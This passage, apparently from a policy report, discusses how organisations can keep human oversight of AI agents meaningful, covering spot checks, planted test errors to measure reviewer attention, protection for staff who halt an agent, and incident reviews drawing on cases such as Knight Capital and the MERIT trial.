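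MIT CISR adds a second test, ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave the right answer open. The telecoms company One New Zealand considers a wrong price unacceptable, but it still lets AI agents upgrade customers' plans because the pricing rules are clear and software can enforce them. Having a person check each price would slow the service and might catch no errors. On this view, people's limited attention should go to decisions that are both serious and open to judgment. Choosing a chemotherapy dose for a patient with failing kidneys is one such decision, whereas software can enforce a maximum legal dose.

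The small payments still need some checks. If the agent runs day and night, two small errors an hour add up to about 17,500 a year and cost almost $900,000. Using one or two of the 20 checks on randomly chosen small payments would reveal the pattern within days.

### Finding out whether reviewers really check

Reviewers could write down their own answer before they see the agent's. This is meant to prevent cases where a person signs but the agent in effect decides. It means doing the work twice, and trials have found no clear gain in accuracy. It may be more useful for measuring how much the agent influences reviewers. Suppose a physician decides one prescription renewal in twenty without seeing the agent's draft. If she agrees with the agent 80% of the time in those cases but 98% of the time when she sees the draft first, the draft is changing many of her decisions. Independent clinicians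 could then judge whether those changes are improvements.

Planting test errors is a more direct way to measure how well people check work. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners find out straight away whether they caught one. A bank could likewise add false invoices to an approver's queue and block their payment.

The earlier worked example suggests that planting errors could also improve checking. In that example, the fully accountable reviewer whose AI is wrong 2% of the time catches 20% of its errors. If planted errors doubled the number of errors she encounters, she would catch about 40% of both real and planted errors, because she can't tell them apart. Undetected real errors would fall from 1.6% to about 1.2% of decisions. This works only if missing a planted error matters as much to her as missing a real one.

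A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%, so a month's results are too imprecise for ranking staff. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In a hospital, a planted false dose that reached a patient could injure them, so it is safer to run these tests on copies of old cases.

IMDA suggests indicators that are easier to collect, such as how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. If a check needs three minutes, a two-second review shows that the reviewer didn't do it. Planted errors help to interpret a low override rate, since a reviewer who rarely overrides the agent but catches most of the planted errors is probably paying attention.

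IMDA also suggests using data to find "outlier" humans whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, but this could backfire. If nine nurses on a ward accept all of the AI's advice and a tenth reads the charts, the tenth is the outlier. Only a minority of nurses in the Black Book survey felt safe overriding AI, and a call from a manager about unusual override figures is unlikely to reassure the rest. A hospital should have someone review the outlier's cases before anyone discusses her performance. It should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting good advice.

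### Protecting people who stop an agent

A right to stop an agent is of little use to a nurse who expects to be punished for a false alarm. She needs a written promise that nobody will discipline her for stopping the agent in good faith, even if the agent turns out to have been right. She also needs someone who is required to respond quickly, so that she isn't left to deal with the consequences alone.

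The main drawback of letting staff halt an agent is needless stops, but these can be worth accepting. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, or $100 million in ten minutes. Suppose that halting its router for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business. A technician who saw more than a 1% chance of a fault that size would have been right to halt it, even though up to 99 in 100 such stops would prove needless. A firm that punishes needless stops will deter staff from making necessary ones. In a hospital, a stop can itself harm patients who may be waiting for the agent's work, so staff must be able to take over that work.

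Other fields have versions of this right. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix it in time. Texas has a "safe harbor" procedure for a nurse who believes an assignment would breach her duty to a patient. If she invokes it in good faith, it protects her from retaliation by her employer and discipline by the nursing board while a committee reviews the question. A Texas hospital would still have to tell its nurses whether the procedure covers suspending an AI agent.

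The nearest thing to a trial of such safeguards is MERIT, which *The Lancet* published in 2005. Researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce emergency teams that ward staff could call directly or to carry on as before. Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called for emergency help almost three times as often as staff in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was not significantly lower.

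MERIT weakens the hope that a clear right to intervene will save lives by itself. Staff often did not call the team even when a patient met the criteria, which probably helps explain the result. Software that automatically calls the team avoids this hesitation. The trial concerned a right to summon help, so it does not show whether nurses would more readily use a right to stop a machine.

### Reviewing incidents

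An incident review can find any of the four forms of unclear authority if investigators ask about authority. They need to know what the agent did, who noticed, who believed they could stop it, and when each of these things happened. Citigroup's basket of orders in May 2022 shows why the times matter. The trader took about 11 minutes to notice the mistake and about three more to cancel the order, so better monitoring could have saved far more time than a clearer right to cancel.

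Logs like those SAFR describes would record the times and the rules that applied, but they can't show that a nurse saw the wrong dose and thought stopping it was the pharmacist's job. Someone has to ask her within a day or two, before learning the outcome changes how she remembers the case. Reviews should also cover near misses in which someone did stop the agent, because these show which rights to stop it work.

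People will report their own mistakes only if doing so is reasonably safe. In the United States, pilots can report theirs to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation generally avoids a fine or suspension. Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

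Confidentiality in medicine can keep a bereaved family from learning what happened, which they are entitled to know. A hospital could run a confidential process in which staff explain what they believed they were allowed to do, and a separate open one that gives the family the facts and names who is accountable. Keeping the two apart takes more staff, and the family's lawyers may well ask for the confidential records.
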